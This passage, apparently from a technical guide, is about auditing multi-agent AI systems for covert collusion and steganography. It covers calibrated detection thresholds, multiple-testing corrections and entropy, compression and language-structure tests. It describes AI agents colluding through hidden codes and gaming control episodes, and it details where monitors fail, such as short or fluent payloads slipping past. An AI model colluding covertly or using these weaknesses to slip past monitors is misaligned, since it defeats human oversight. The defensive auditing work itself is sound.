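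Reasoning traces are harder to control than messages because the same model writes and reads them, so the auditor can't remove the partner. Wiping the memory also fails if training has built the habit into the model. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on the replies of colluders, then gave them the same honest prompt as the other agents. The fine-tuned agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while the unmodified model never did.

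Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter plants the code. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues took readable traces and scrambled a chosen share of the words with Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. In another, they trained some copies of a model to write code words such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails while tracking coin flips, and trained another copy only to get the answer right. The unscrambled traces and those from the last copy did not contain the planted code, though they might have contained other codes. Such experiments can show that a detector finds a known code, but not that a deployed model's traces are free of hidden codes.

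An auditor can use part of this approach by withholding a private fact from a sender. The sender then cannot leak that fact, so its messages are innocent with respect to it. Anwar and colleagues' own solution, the steganographic gap, needs no innocent sample because it compares how much a message helps two different readers.

### Setting the threshold from control scores

Once the auditor has controls, conformal calibration turns their scores into a threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes it for cases where the auditor sees only the agents' behavior. The controls must be ones that played no part in training the detector. Mohsin and Rahman give the exact rule. Sort the m control scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position

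k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉,

where α is the acceptable false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 499 controls and an α of 1%, k is 0.99 × 500 = 495, so the threshold is the 495th-lowest control score. If a new innocent message resembles the controls, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 500 positions in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if its score lands in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/500, or 1%.

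The rule needs at least 99 controls for a 1% false-positive rate and 999 for 0.1%. With 36 controls, either rate would require a 37th score, which does not exist, so the lowest rate the rule can guarantee is 1/37, or 2.7%. The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. With exactly 99 controls and a 1% target, about one auditor in 20 would get a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 3%.

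All of this assumes that new innocent traffic resembles the old. A model update, a new tool or a reworded prompt can break that assumption. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set in the usual way missed its target false-positive rate on instructions with new wording, because honest agents that had received instructions scored higher than expected. When they instead set the threshold on a wording that was not in the detector's training data, the false-positive rate was 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6% for a 5% target. Resetting a threshold this way requires only new innocent traffic, not examples of collusion.

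Ghanem also assumes that the adversary does not influence the control episodes. Agents that recognised a control episode could write strangely on purpose, which would raise the threshold and let their later messages pass. Control episodes should therefore look like ordinary work to the agents in them.

### Why most alarms are false when payloads are rare

A threshold that meets its target false-positive rate can still produce far more false alarms than true detections when payloads are rare. Suppose an auditor scans a million messages, ten of which have payloads, using a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches nine of the ten, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 innocent messages.

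| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 9 in 19 |

An alarm at the 1% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds of a payload by 90, but those odds started at about one in 100,000, so the message is still almost certainly innocent. SETI searches have the same problem. For Proxima Centauri, the on-off comparison left only one event for every 809 hits, yet all 5,160 events were false alarms.

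A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, about eight true alarms and 100 false ones remain. In practice the errors often overlap. A compressed file could trip both an entropy test and a test for unusual characters, so the second test would remove far fewer false alarms than calculated here.

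The auditor can also count alarms by pair of agents instead of judging each message alone. Suppose the million messages come from 1,000 pairs that send 1,000 messages each, and one pair sent all ten payloads. At the 1% rate, an innocent pair sets off about ten alarms and the guilty pair about 19. Around seven of the 999 innocent pairs would reach 19 by chance, so the auditor would have a handful of pairs to investigate instead of 10,000 messages. Counting by pair is much less effective if the ten payloads come from ten different pairs.

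### How many controls a claim needs

A detector that raises no false alarms on 36 controls may sound perfect, but a detector with an 8% false-positive rate would pass the same check 5% of the time, since 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 8%. In general, after n controls with no false alarms, the 95% upper bound p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

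which is close to 3/n. A claim of 1% therefore takes 299 controls without a single false alarm, and a claim of 0.1% takes almost 3,000. One false alarm raises the requirement for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. The 0.001% rate in the last row of the table above would take about 300,000 clean controls.

Published results often rest on fewer innocent examples. Mohsin and Rahman note that one part of a leading benchmark for activation probes has at most a few dozen honest episodes. They used 1,900 controls to measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 3,894 to measure it at 0.1%. At the lower rate, even 3,894 controls allow only about four false alarms. Imran found four false alarms in 300 recordings, which gave a 95% range of 0.5% to 3.4%, so the true rate could have been more than three times the intended rate.

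These figures also hold only if the controls are independent of one another, and 300 messages from a few conversations are not. A standard correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same conversation. With ten conversations of 30 messages each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 messages are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. If none set off the alarm, the upper bound is 3.8% instead of 1%. Collecting more conversations would lower this bound far more than collecting longer ones.

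### Correcting for many tests

Searching a large system multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so running five tests on each pair means 950 tests in total. At a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor should expect nine or ten false alarms even if every agent is innocent.

Dividing the acceptable overall rate among the tests, as described earlier, is called the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 950 tests must use a false-alarm rate of 0.05/950, or about 1 in 19,000. Conformal calibration would then need at least 18,999 controls for each test, which few auditors will have.

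Another method, which needs fewer control runs, is to repeat the whole search on innocent runs. The auditor runs all 950 tests on each control run of the full system, puts the scores on a common scale, records only the highest score from each run, and sets the threshold from these highest scores. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 control runs, though more would make the threshold steadier. This method also accounts for tests that tend to go off together. Bonferroni ignores that overlap, so it is stricter than necessary.

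If the auditor can tolerate some false alarms and mainly wants a useful shortlist, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better suited. The auditor first chooses q, the share of the shortlist that may be false alarms, on average. Each test then needs a p-value, which is the probability that innocent traffic would score at least as high as the suspect traffic. With m controls, the auditor can calculate it as (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high)/(m + 1). The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q, divided by the number of tests. It flags that result and all those before it.

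Suppose four of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, and the other six give p-values above 0.2. For a q of 5%, the first four Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags all four results. Bonferroni would apply the 0.005 limit to every test and flag only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or their p-values tend to rise together, but it can fail under other kinds of dependence.

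All of these corrections fail if the auditor forgets to count some of the tests. Sheikh and colleagues point out that the software had picked BLC1 as the most interesting of potentially hundreds of signals produced by the same electronics. An auditor who tries 12 ways of splitting text into symbols and reports the most striking one has run 12 tests. The simplest protection is to write down the tests and the standard for success beforehand. Imran did this for a filter meant to reduce the classifier's false alarms, requiring that it also lower recall by no more than 10 percentage points. The filter removed genuine detections at the same rate as false alarms, which a count of false alarms alone would not have shown.

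Watching the same agents for weeks is also repeated testing. Wald's sequential test accounts for this, but the auditor must know what traffic with a payload would look like. Rose and colleagues describe an alternative that needs only the baseline. The auditor converts the p-value of each new batch of messages into an evidence score, for example 0.5/√p, and multiplies the scores together. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, while a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71, which lowers the product.

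The alarm threshold is the same as in Wald's test, so at a 1% false-positive rate, three batches in a row with p-values of 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm. Ville's inequality guarantees that innocent traffic has at most a 1% chance of reaching that threshold, however long the auditor watches. This requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which the auditor can ensure by using fresh controls for each batch. The alarm comes later than it would in a test with a fixed number of messages.

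## Measuring entropy and compressibility

Once the auditor has controls, they can start by measuring how predictable the suspect text is. Entropy measures this from character frequencies, and compressibility from how far software can shrink the text. Both give misleading figures for short strings and encoded data, and even a correct figure can't distinguish a message from noise.

### Estimating entropy by counting

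The simplest estimate of entropy, called the plug-in estimate, puts the frequency of each character in the text into the entropy formula in place of its unknown probability. In the string 01010101…, half the characters are 0 and half are 1, so the estimate is 1 bit per character. A fair coin flip has the same entropy, but the next character of this string is easy to predict.

The auditor can expose the pattern by counting overlapping pairs of adjacent characters in the string. Only 01 and 10 appear, about equally often, so the pair entropy is 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for coin tosses.

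Subtracting the single-character entropy from the pair entropy gives the uncertainty that remains about a character for someone who knows the previous one. In this string it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The same subtraction works for longer blocks:

h(k) = H(k) − H(k − 1),

where H(k) is the entropy of blocks of k characters. As k grows, h(k) falls toward the entropy rate, which is the average information each new character adds for someone who has seen everything before it. For English, it is the 1.5 bits per letter that went into the earlier estimate of how much text a codebreaker needs.

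The auditor would therefore like to use long blocks, but the number of possible blocks soon exceeds the amount of text. The 16 hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f) can form 256 pairs, 4,096 triples and 65,536 blocks of four.

### Why 1,000 random characters look structured

Suppose a program draws 1,000 hexadecimal characters at random, each with probability 1/16. The true entropy is 4 bits for a single character, 8 for a pair and 12 for a triple. The plug-in estimates will almost always be lower. Some characters turn up more often than others by chance, and the formula treats this unevenness as a real habit of the source. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a proof that the plug-in estimate is too low on average, by about

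(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where K is the number of possible symbols and N is the number of observations.

For single characters, the shortfall is 15/(2 × 1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.01 bits. For pair entropy, calculated from the string's 999 overlapping pairs, the formula gives about 0.18 bits. The actual shortfall is slightly larger because the formula omits smaller terms.

The approximation fails for triples. The string contains only 998 of them, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 998, or about 10 bits, even if every triple is different. A few triples repeat by chance, which lowers the typical estimate to 9.7 bits.

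| Block | Possible blocks | True entropy (bits) | Typical estimate (bits) | Apparent uncertainty about the last character (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single character | 16 | 4 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Pair | 256 | 8 | 7.80 | 3.81 |
| Triple | 4,096 | 12 | 9.73 | 1.93 |

These characters are completely random, but an auditor who trusted the last column would conclude that two characters reveal about half the information in the next one, which would be a strong sign of structure.

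The Miller–Madow correction tries to fix the bias by adding back the expected shortfall. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) gives a version that calculates the shortfall using the number of different symbols in the sample. A string like this one contains about 886 different triples, so the corrected triple entropy is 10.4 bits, which is still far too low. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) uses the number of possible symbols instead. This gives 12.7 bits, which exceeds the 12-bit maximum for 4,096 possible triples. The same paper shows that the plug-in estimate becomes reliable only when observations far outnumber possible symbols.

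Estimates of mutual information have the opposite bias. Mutual information can be calculated by adding the entropies of two variables and subtracting their joint entropy. The pair has more possible outcomes than either variable alone, so the joint entropy is underestimated the most and the result is too high. Neighbouring characters in the random string appear to share about 0.17 bits, though the true figure is zero. An auditor who measures mutual information between two agents' messages will therefore get a positive result even if the agents have never communicated.

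Bias corrections can make estimates worse when data is sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections on mutual information measured inside neural networks. The Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits with plentiful data. With sparse data it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2, although mutual information can't be negative. An auditor can recognize a negative estimate as wrong, but the other corrections in the comparison failed without any such sign.

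### Comparing with shuffled and simulated strings

The best remedy is to compare the suspect string with controls that have the same bias. The auditor generates 999 random hexadecimal strings, each 1,000 characters long, and computes their triple entropy in the same way. They will average about 9.7 bits. If the suspect string also scores 9.7, the bias is enough to explain why it falls short of 12.

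Shuffling the suspect string is another way to make controls. A shuffled copy contains the same characters in random order, so any difference from the original must come from the order. Suppose the suspect string alternates between characters from 0–7 and characters from 8–f, and is otherwise random. Its single-character entropy is about 3.99 bits, the same as for a fully random string. Its pair entropy is about 6.9 bits, whereas nearly all shuffled copies score within 0.05 bits of 7.8. If none of 999 shuffled copies scores as low as the original, the p-value is 1/1,000.

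Comparing a string with simulated random strings can reveal patterns that comparing it with shuffled copies of itself cannot. If a sender used the character "a" half the time but in random positions, every shuffled copy would have the same excess, so only a comparison with uniformly random strings would reveal it.

For readable text, both kinds of control are too weak. English is so ordered that any sentence would differ from a shuffled copy of its letters. Shuffling whole words is a slightly stricter test, but it still shows only whether word order matters. To find out whether English messages are unusual, an auditor needs to compare them with matched innocent traffic.

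### Using a compressor to set an upper limit

A lossless compressor shrinks a file so that another program can restore it exactly. If gzip, a common compressor, reduces a 10,000-byte log to 3,000 bytes, then 3,000 bytes plus the fixed size of the decompressor are enough to reproduce the log. That total is an upper limit on the information in the log. The true amount may be far smaller, because the compressor may have missed a pattern.

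Gzip belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of compressors, which look for repeated passages. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016), in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*, discuss how to recognise compressed messages from aliens and explain one member of the family. This compressor cuts a string into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. It would cut abababababab into a, b, ab, aba, ba and bab. Every new piece is an earlier piece plus one character, so the program can store a pointer to the earlier piece and the extra character. Pieces grow faster in repetitive text than in random text.

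The method needs no prior knowledge of the character frequencies, and for many kinds of source its estimate approaches the true entropy rate as the text gets longer. It performs poorly on short messages. Gzip also adds 18 bytes of header and trailer to every file, which can make a short message's compressed file larger than the original. Comparing the message with controls of the same length removes this problem too.

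Gzip is far from the best possible compressor for text. According to *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026), gzip and the newer zstd typically shrink natural language only to between a quarter and a third of its size, because they exploit local repetition but miss connections of meaning across long passages. At one byte per character, that is 2 to 2.7 bits per character.

### Kolmogorov complexity

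A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An ideal compressor would find that program. Gzip compresses a million digits of π no better than random digits, but a short program can print the digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short search program could use it to go through all million-bit strings in order and print the first whose complexity was at least a million bits. But that search program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it printed would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan point out that, as a result, nobody can prove that a particular string is incompressible if it is long enough, even though most long strings are.

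Success in compressing a string is more informative than failure. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and far fewer short files to represent them, so whatever compressor the auditor uses, fewer than one string in a million can shrink by 21 bits or more. If a compressor the auditor chose in advance shortens a supposedly random string of raw bits by 30 bits, the string almost certainly has structure, though that structure may be something ordinary, such as a file header. If the compressor fails, the string may be random, or it may follow a rule that the compressor cannot detect.

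### How the format changes the result

Compressors work on bytes, and each byte can hold 8 bits. Text formats use only part of that capacity, so random data in a text format always compresses. Each base64 character, for example, represents 6 bits but occupies a whole byte. A perfect compressor could therefore reduce random base64 to 6/8, or 75%, of its length.

| Random data written as | Bits of information per character | Smallest average size after compression |
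|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 8 | 100% |
| Base64 | 6 | 75% |
| Hexadecimal | 4 | 50% |
| Decimal digits | 3.32 | 42% |
| Version 4 UUID with hyphens | 3.39 on average | 42% |

Random hexadecimal text stored as 8-bit characters can be compressed by about half, because each character carries only 4 bits of information. An auditor who sees this reduction might mistake the text for a language. Real compressors fall slightly short of this limit, especially on short strings.

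Formats can also hide structure. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the same word can be encoded differently depending on where it falls in a three-byte group. For example, "the" becomes dGhl at the start of a group, but " the", with a leading space, becomes a string that begins IHRoZQ. A compressor that looks for repeated passages will therefore miss many of the repetitions in the original text.

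The auditor should decode standard formats before measuring entropy or compressibility. If the format is unknown, the auditor can compare the data with random data in the same alphabet. The auditor should also measure each field separately, because a message containing English sentences and one encrypted attachment can have an average entropy that looks ordinary.

### Surprisal as code length

A language model can compress text much better than gzip. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) describes how the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear multiply to give the probability of the whole text. A method called arithmetic coding then turns that probability into a compressed file.

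Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each token, in proportion to the token's probability. Suppose the model gives three tokens in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The final interval has a width of 1/128, and the coder needs enough binary digits to identify it. The surprisals of the three tokens are 1, 2 and 4 bits, which add up to 7. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general rule, that the compressed length is approximately

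−Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens).

The real file is slightly longer. The formula in *Information Capacity* (2025) gives 8 bits for this example, and limited arithmetic precision can add a tiny amount more. The auditor doesn't need to create the file, because the sum of the surprisals gives its approximate length.

*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out that every lossless compressor implies a set of probabilities and works well if they match the data. Language models predict which words follow which much better than gzip does. The paper cites results in which two of them, Llama 2 and Chinchilla, compressed text and even images significantly better than the best standard compressors. Compressed size measured this way excludes the model itself, which may be many gigabytes, but that doesn't matter when the auditor uses one model to compare several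 messages.

A high surprisal can mean that the text carries a lot of information, or that the model is a poor match for it. The average surprisal is the sum of the two effects:

average surprisal = H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where P is the true source and Q is the model's prediction. The coin from the first section, which lands heads 90% of the time, has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A model that expects a fair coin assigns 1 bit to every toss. The extra 0.53 bits are the relative entropy, and they reflect the model's ignorance of the coin.

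Agents' shared jargon is likely to score high for the same reason. The auditor can check this by scoring a message twice, first without the log and then after the model has read earlier parts of it. If a passage takes 400 bits the first time and 250 the second, the 150-bit drop fits jargon better than random characters. A newly generated UUID would still take about 122 bits on average, however much of the log the model had read. The auditor should score only the UUID's first appearance in the log, because the model can predict later ones in far fewer bits by copying it.

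A message with low surprisal can still carry a hidden payload, since a sender can encode one in fluent English. The auditor would then have to compare the message's word choices with those an innocent sender would have made.

### Why neither extreme identifies a message

Messages and non-messages can both have very low or very high entropy, so an extreme value alone is not enough to tell whether a machine is idling or communicating secretly.

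| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Very low entropy | The regular pulses of a pulsar, a spinning remnant of a dead star; a model stuck in a loop | A beacon that repeats one signal; an agent that writes HOLD each time the others should wait |
| Very high entropy | White noise; a random session identifier | A well-compressed or encrypted file |

Near-maximum entropy is especially confusing because good compression and good encryption both produce it. Compression removes patterns to save space, while encryption removes them because a codebreaker could exploit them. *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) describes the output of any strong modern encryption as effectively indistinguishable from random, and therefore impossible to compress. That is why backup services compress files before encrypting them. This order gives the auditor a small clue,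 since ordinary documents often become much smaller when they are backed up this way.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore argue in *The Physical Limits of Communication* that the most efficient radio message would look like the glow of a warm object to anyone who did not know the code. They start from Shannon's result that a channel carries the most information when all messages are equally likely. A steady stream of such messages looks completely random to an outsider.

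They then imagined a long tube with mirrored walls, filled with light. Each possible message corresponds to one exact arrangement of photons in the tube. The sender has a fixed average amount of energy and wants to choose among as many arrangements as possible. That is a problem physicists had already solved, because the formula for information is the same as the formula for the entropy of a gas of photons. The solution puts an average of

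1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

photons in each state of energy ε, where T is a temperature that depends on the energy budget. This is black-body radiation, the spectrum of a perfect thermal emitter. Opening one end of the tube sends the message on its way without changing that spectrum.

Searching narrow frequency bands for patterns would not help an eavesdropper, because an optimal message has none. Any pattern would mean that the sender could have packed in more information. However, if the sender uses only the timing, energy and polarisation of the photons, and not their direction, the message has the spectrum of a one-dimensional black body, which an observer can easily tell from the usual kind. Lachmann and colleagues called the argument a thought experiment because they had not shown how to build such a transmitter.

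Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar Communication. III. Optimal Frequency to Maximize Data Rate*, accepted the mathematics for an observer who doesn't know the code and for empty space that absorbs nothing, but objected that real stars are poor black bodies. Elements in a star absorb light at particular frequencies and leave dark lines in its spectrum. In one survey of 789,593 spectra, only 17 stars matched a perfect black body to within about 1%. A perfect match would stand out, and Hippke and Forgan would treat it as a prime candidate for an artificial signal.

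They also doubted that a sensible sender would use the whole spectrum. Gas between the stars blocks some frequencies almost completely, and a sender who avoided them would leave sharp rectangular gaps that natural sources lack. The gain would also be small, because a narrow-band laser can already vary its timing and frequency in about 10 billion ways per second, and adding more options increases the information per photon only logarithmically. A wider spectrum would be worthwhile only for a signal so bright that astronomers would almost certainly notice it.

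The reply shifts the focus from how random a signal is to what else in the same place would be that random. An auditor can apply the same test to a log. A perfectly random string would be very odd in the middle of a sentence about pumps, though it is ordinary in a session identifier field. Text channels also restrict what a sender can transmit, just as interstellar gas does. An efficient payload must at least fit the permitted characters and field lengths, which may leave visible gaps in the characters and lengths it uses. This reasoning doesn't help on the many agent channels where random strings are routine.

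### What randomness test suites can establish

Cryptographers have long used sets of statistical tests to look for faults in random number generators. The best known set is SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin et al., 2010), published by NIST, the US standards agency. Each of its 15 tests produces a p-value. If the tests were independent and a p-value below 0.01 counted as a failure, a perfect generator would fail at least one test about 14% of the time.

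The simplest test, according to NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests*, checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. The auditor divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of the number of bits. In a million bits with 501,500 ones, the difference is 3,000 and the square root is 1,000, so the result is 3. A random sequence would stray at least that far 0.27% of the time, so this sequence fails the test. Other tests look at runs of identical bits, repeating cycles, or how often short patterns occur.

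Most agent messages are too short for these tests to have much statistical power. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) gives a million bits as the typical input. That is 250,000 hexadecimal characters, or the free bits of about 8,200 UUIDs. The 1,000-character string has only 4,000 bits. It would need about 2,082 ones, instead of the expected 2,000, to fail the counting test at the 1% level, so a weaker bias would usually pass.

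A failure is good evidence that the bits are not uniformly random, provided the auditor has allowed for the number of tests, but it doesn't show why. Saarinen points out that good physical sources of randomness usually fail too, because their raw output is slightly uneven and needs further processing.

A pass is much weaker evidence. Saarinen found that the suite's own sample generators pass despite being insecure. One repeats a byte every 1,024 bytes, a pattern that statistics alone should reveal, yet the tests don't detect it. Standard encryption algorithms pass even with a publicly known key. An encrypted payload and a genuine session identifier would both pass for the same reason.

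Bassham and colleagues had warned that no set of statistical tests could certify a generator, and that testing was no substitute for trying to break it. In April 2022, NIST (2022) decided to revise their document and reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. *Testing the tests* lists further problems, including imprecise constants, wrong examples and bugs in the official software. An auditor who still finds the suite useful should first run it on thousands of random strings with the same length and format as the messages being audited, to see how often they fail.

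### Telling compressed data from encrypted data

An unknown block with high entropy is often a compressed file, and the auditor may be able to identify the format. This is easiest from the beginning of the file, where most formats have a recognisable header. *MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise 125 file types from any part of a file. It was right 85.5% of the time when given the first 1.4 kilobytes of a transmission. It was also tested on random 4-kilobyte blocks from a disk. Nearly all of these came from the middle of a file, and on those its accuracy fell to 26.6%. Two widely used tools designed for whole files scored 9.3% and 11.2% on the same blocks.

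De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, studied the narrower question of whether a fragment without a header is compressed or encrypted. Entropy alone was not enough to tell, because in 2,048-byte fragments the entropy of encrypted data overlapped with that of every compressed format they compared except PNG images.

EnCoD is a neural network trained on how often each of the 256 byte values occurs. It was about 82% accurate on 512-byte fragments and 92% on 8-kilobyte ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The SP 800-22 tests came close to EnCoD's accuracy only at 8 kilobytes. A chi-square test, which sums the squared differences between the actual and expected byte counts, each divided by the expected count, had low accuracy at every size.

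Those overall figures exclude xz, a particularly efficient compressor. More efficient compression leaves fewer patterns for a classifier to detect, and on xz fragments of up to 2 kilobytes, every method scored about 50%, no better than chance. EnCoD reached about 70% on 8-kilobyte fragments.

Entropy is difficult to measure in short fragments because they contain so few examples of each byte value, only two on average in 512 bytes. The plug-in entropy of 512 random bytes is about 7.6 bits per byte, compared with 7.98 for 8 kilobytes. For a 64-byte message it cannot exceed 6, however well the sender encrypted it. An alarm threshold fixed at, say, 7.9 bits would miss every short payload.

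If 1% of fragments were encrypted and a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabeled 8% of both encrypted and unencrypted fragments, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. De Gaspari and colleagues advised against automatically blocking traffic or stopping a program on the basis of any single method. An auditor also can't tell from a correct label whether a file is being used for hidden communication, because a compressed file can contain a message and an encrypted one may be a routine backup.

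### High entropy as a warning sign

Security software nevertheless treats high entropy as a warning sign. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, so a program that suddenly writes a lot of random-looking data is suspicious. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) describes an entropy near 8 bits per byte as a common sign of encrypted or compressed data. High entropy is a more useful warning when it is a change from normal. A folder of photographs always has high entropy, but there are few innocent explanations for a folder of plain text reaching 8 bits per byte overnight. A sudden rise in the entropy of a text field in an agent's messages is suspicious for the same reason.

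The largest published example of such an alarm is China's national firewall, which began blocking internet connections for looking too random in November 2021. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the rule by sending test data across the border and recording which connections failed. The firewall allowed a connection if the first packet of data met any of these conditions:

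- on average, no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 of the 8 bits in each byte were ones;
- the first six bytes were printable characters;
- more than half of all the bytes were printable;
- more than 20 printable bytes appeared in a row;
- the packet matched one of two common web protocols, TLS or HTTP.

It treated whatever remained as suspect. The first condition is a crude entropy test. Random bytes contain four 1 bits on average, and in a 100-byte packet that average has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Both limits are more than four standard deviations from the expected value, so random packets of that length almost always fall between them. Nearly a fifth of random 10-byte packets would fall outside them.

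Wu and colleagues ran the inferred rule on live traffic at a US university and estimated that it would wrongly block about 0.6% of normal connections. In a talk of the same title, Wu said the actual blocking ended on March 15, 2023.

The rule would be almost useless on a typical agent log. Base64 and hexadecimal consist entirely of printable characters, so an encrypted file in either format would meet three of the five conditions. The auditor would have to decode the text first and set limits from the agents' innocent traffic. Even then, an alarm would show only that the bytes looked random, and session identifiers, compressed attachments and encrypted backups would set it off.

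## Testing for the structure of a language

Human language is less repetitive than the output of a model stuck in a loop and more predictable than encrypted data. According to *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies might react to a message from another civilisation, an uncompressed message should also have detectable structure and an entropy between those extremes. Researchers who study animal calls or plan for alien signals use several tests for such structure. The tests don't require a translation, so an auditor can run them on a long passage that nobody has decoded. *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025) likewise assumes that SETI researchers can recognise structure first and infer meaning later.

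### Fitting Zipf's law

In most long texts, the commonest word occurs about twice as often as the second commonest and three times as often as the third. This pattern is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf. If r is a word's rank, its frequency is roughly proportional to

1 / r^α,

with α close to 1.

To test for the structure of a language, the auditor counts how often each word occurs, ranks the words by count, plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the rank, and fits a straight line. If four coined words occur 120, 60, 40 and 30 times, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1. *Development of Social Vocalizations in Mice* explains that biologists treat a slope of −1 as a balance between variety and repetition. A slope nearer 0 suggests more varied and random signals, and a steeper slope suggests more repetition.

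Ranking symbols by frequency can produce a slope by chance. Suppose a source uses 27 symbols equally often, so the true slope is 0. In a sample of 493 symbols, some will come up more often by chance, and sorting puts those first, which makes the fitted slope about −0.25. The auditor should therefore compare the suspect slope with slopes from random controls of the same length. A straight-line fit also gives a word seen once as much weight as a word seen a thousand times. Maximum likelihood avoids that problem by finding the α that makes the observed counts most probable.

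Zipf's law of abbreviation holds that the elements a system uses more often are shorter, and Menzerath's law holds that longer sequences consist of shorter parts. *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)* defines both laws and reports that three species of duetting primates mostly do not follow Menzerath's law. Those animals certainly exchange signals, so an auditor can't treat a failure to follow Menzerath's law as proof that nothing is being communicated.

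### Dolphins and whales

The most influential animal study is McCowan, Hanser and Doyle's *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems* (1999). They sorted the whistles of captive bottlenose dolphins into types and found a Zipf slope close to −1. They also measured conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given the previous ones. Smith (2013), in *Complexity in Animal Communication*, collected their figures and those from several other species. Entropies below are in bits.

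| Source | Different symbols | Sample | No context | One previous symbol | Two previous symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English letters | 27, with the space | – | 4.14 | 3.56 | 3.30 |
| Bottlenose dolphin whistles | 27 | 493 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| Humpback whale calls | 6 | 202 | 2.15 | 2.00 | – |
| European starling song | 105 | 4,811 | 6.03 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| European skylark song | 170 | 10,000 | 7.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
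| Wood thrush song | 35 | 777 | 4.64 | 3.33 | 1.09 |

A memoryless source would have the same entropy in every column. From the first column to the last, entropy falls by 71% for dolphin whistles and by 20% for English letters. Taken at face value, the dolphin result means that a whistle depends heavily on the two before it.

But much of the fall may come from the bias in small samples. By Smith's rule of thumb, the number of observations should be several times the square of the number of symbols. For 27 whistle types the square is 729, and the dolphin data contains only 346 pairs. The skylark data would need several times 28,900 observations. Smith called for samples in the thousands, and McCowan and colleagues had also wanted larger data sets.

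The slope of −1 is also less informative than it sounds. An exact Zipf distribution over 27 types would have an entropy of about 4.0 bits. The measured entropy was 1.92 bits, so a few whistles dominated the sample much more than Zipf's law predicts. A line can have the right slope and still fit badly, so the auditor should also look at the plotted points.

Laurance Doyle, one of the three, later followed two infant dolphins. According to The World (2019), their whistles at first had a flatter distribution, like the babbling of human babies, and did not fit Zipf's law until the dolphins were 20 months old. The parallel with human babies is appealing but rests on only two animals.

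All these results depend on how researchers divide the sound into units. McCowan's computer method sorted whistles by shape. *Facts about signature whistles of bottlenose dolphins, Tursiops truncatus* compared it with ten human judges, who grouped 20 whistles from each of 20 dolphins by eye. On average, the judges put 18.9 of a dolphin's 20 whistles in the same group. McCowan's method was highly inaccurate at matching whistles to the dolphins that made them. If a program sorts whistles into the wrong types, the frequencies of those types partly reflect how the program sorts. *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication* found a similar problem in small apes, where evidence for the law of abbreviation depended on the unit of analysis.

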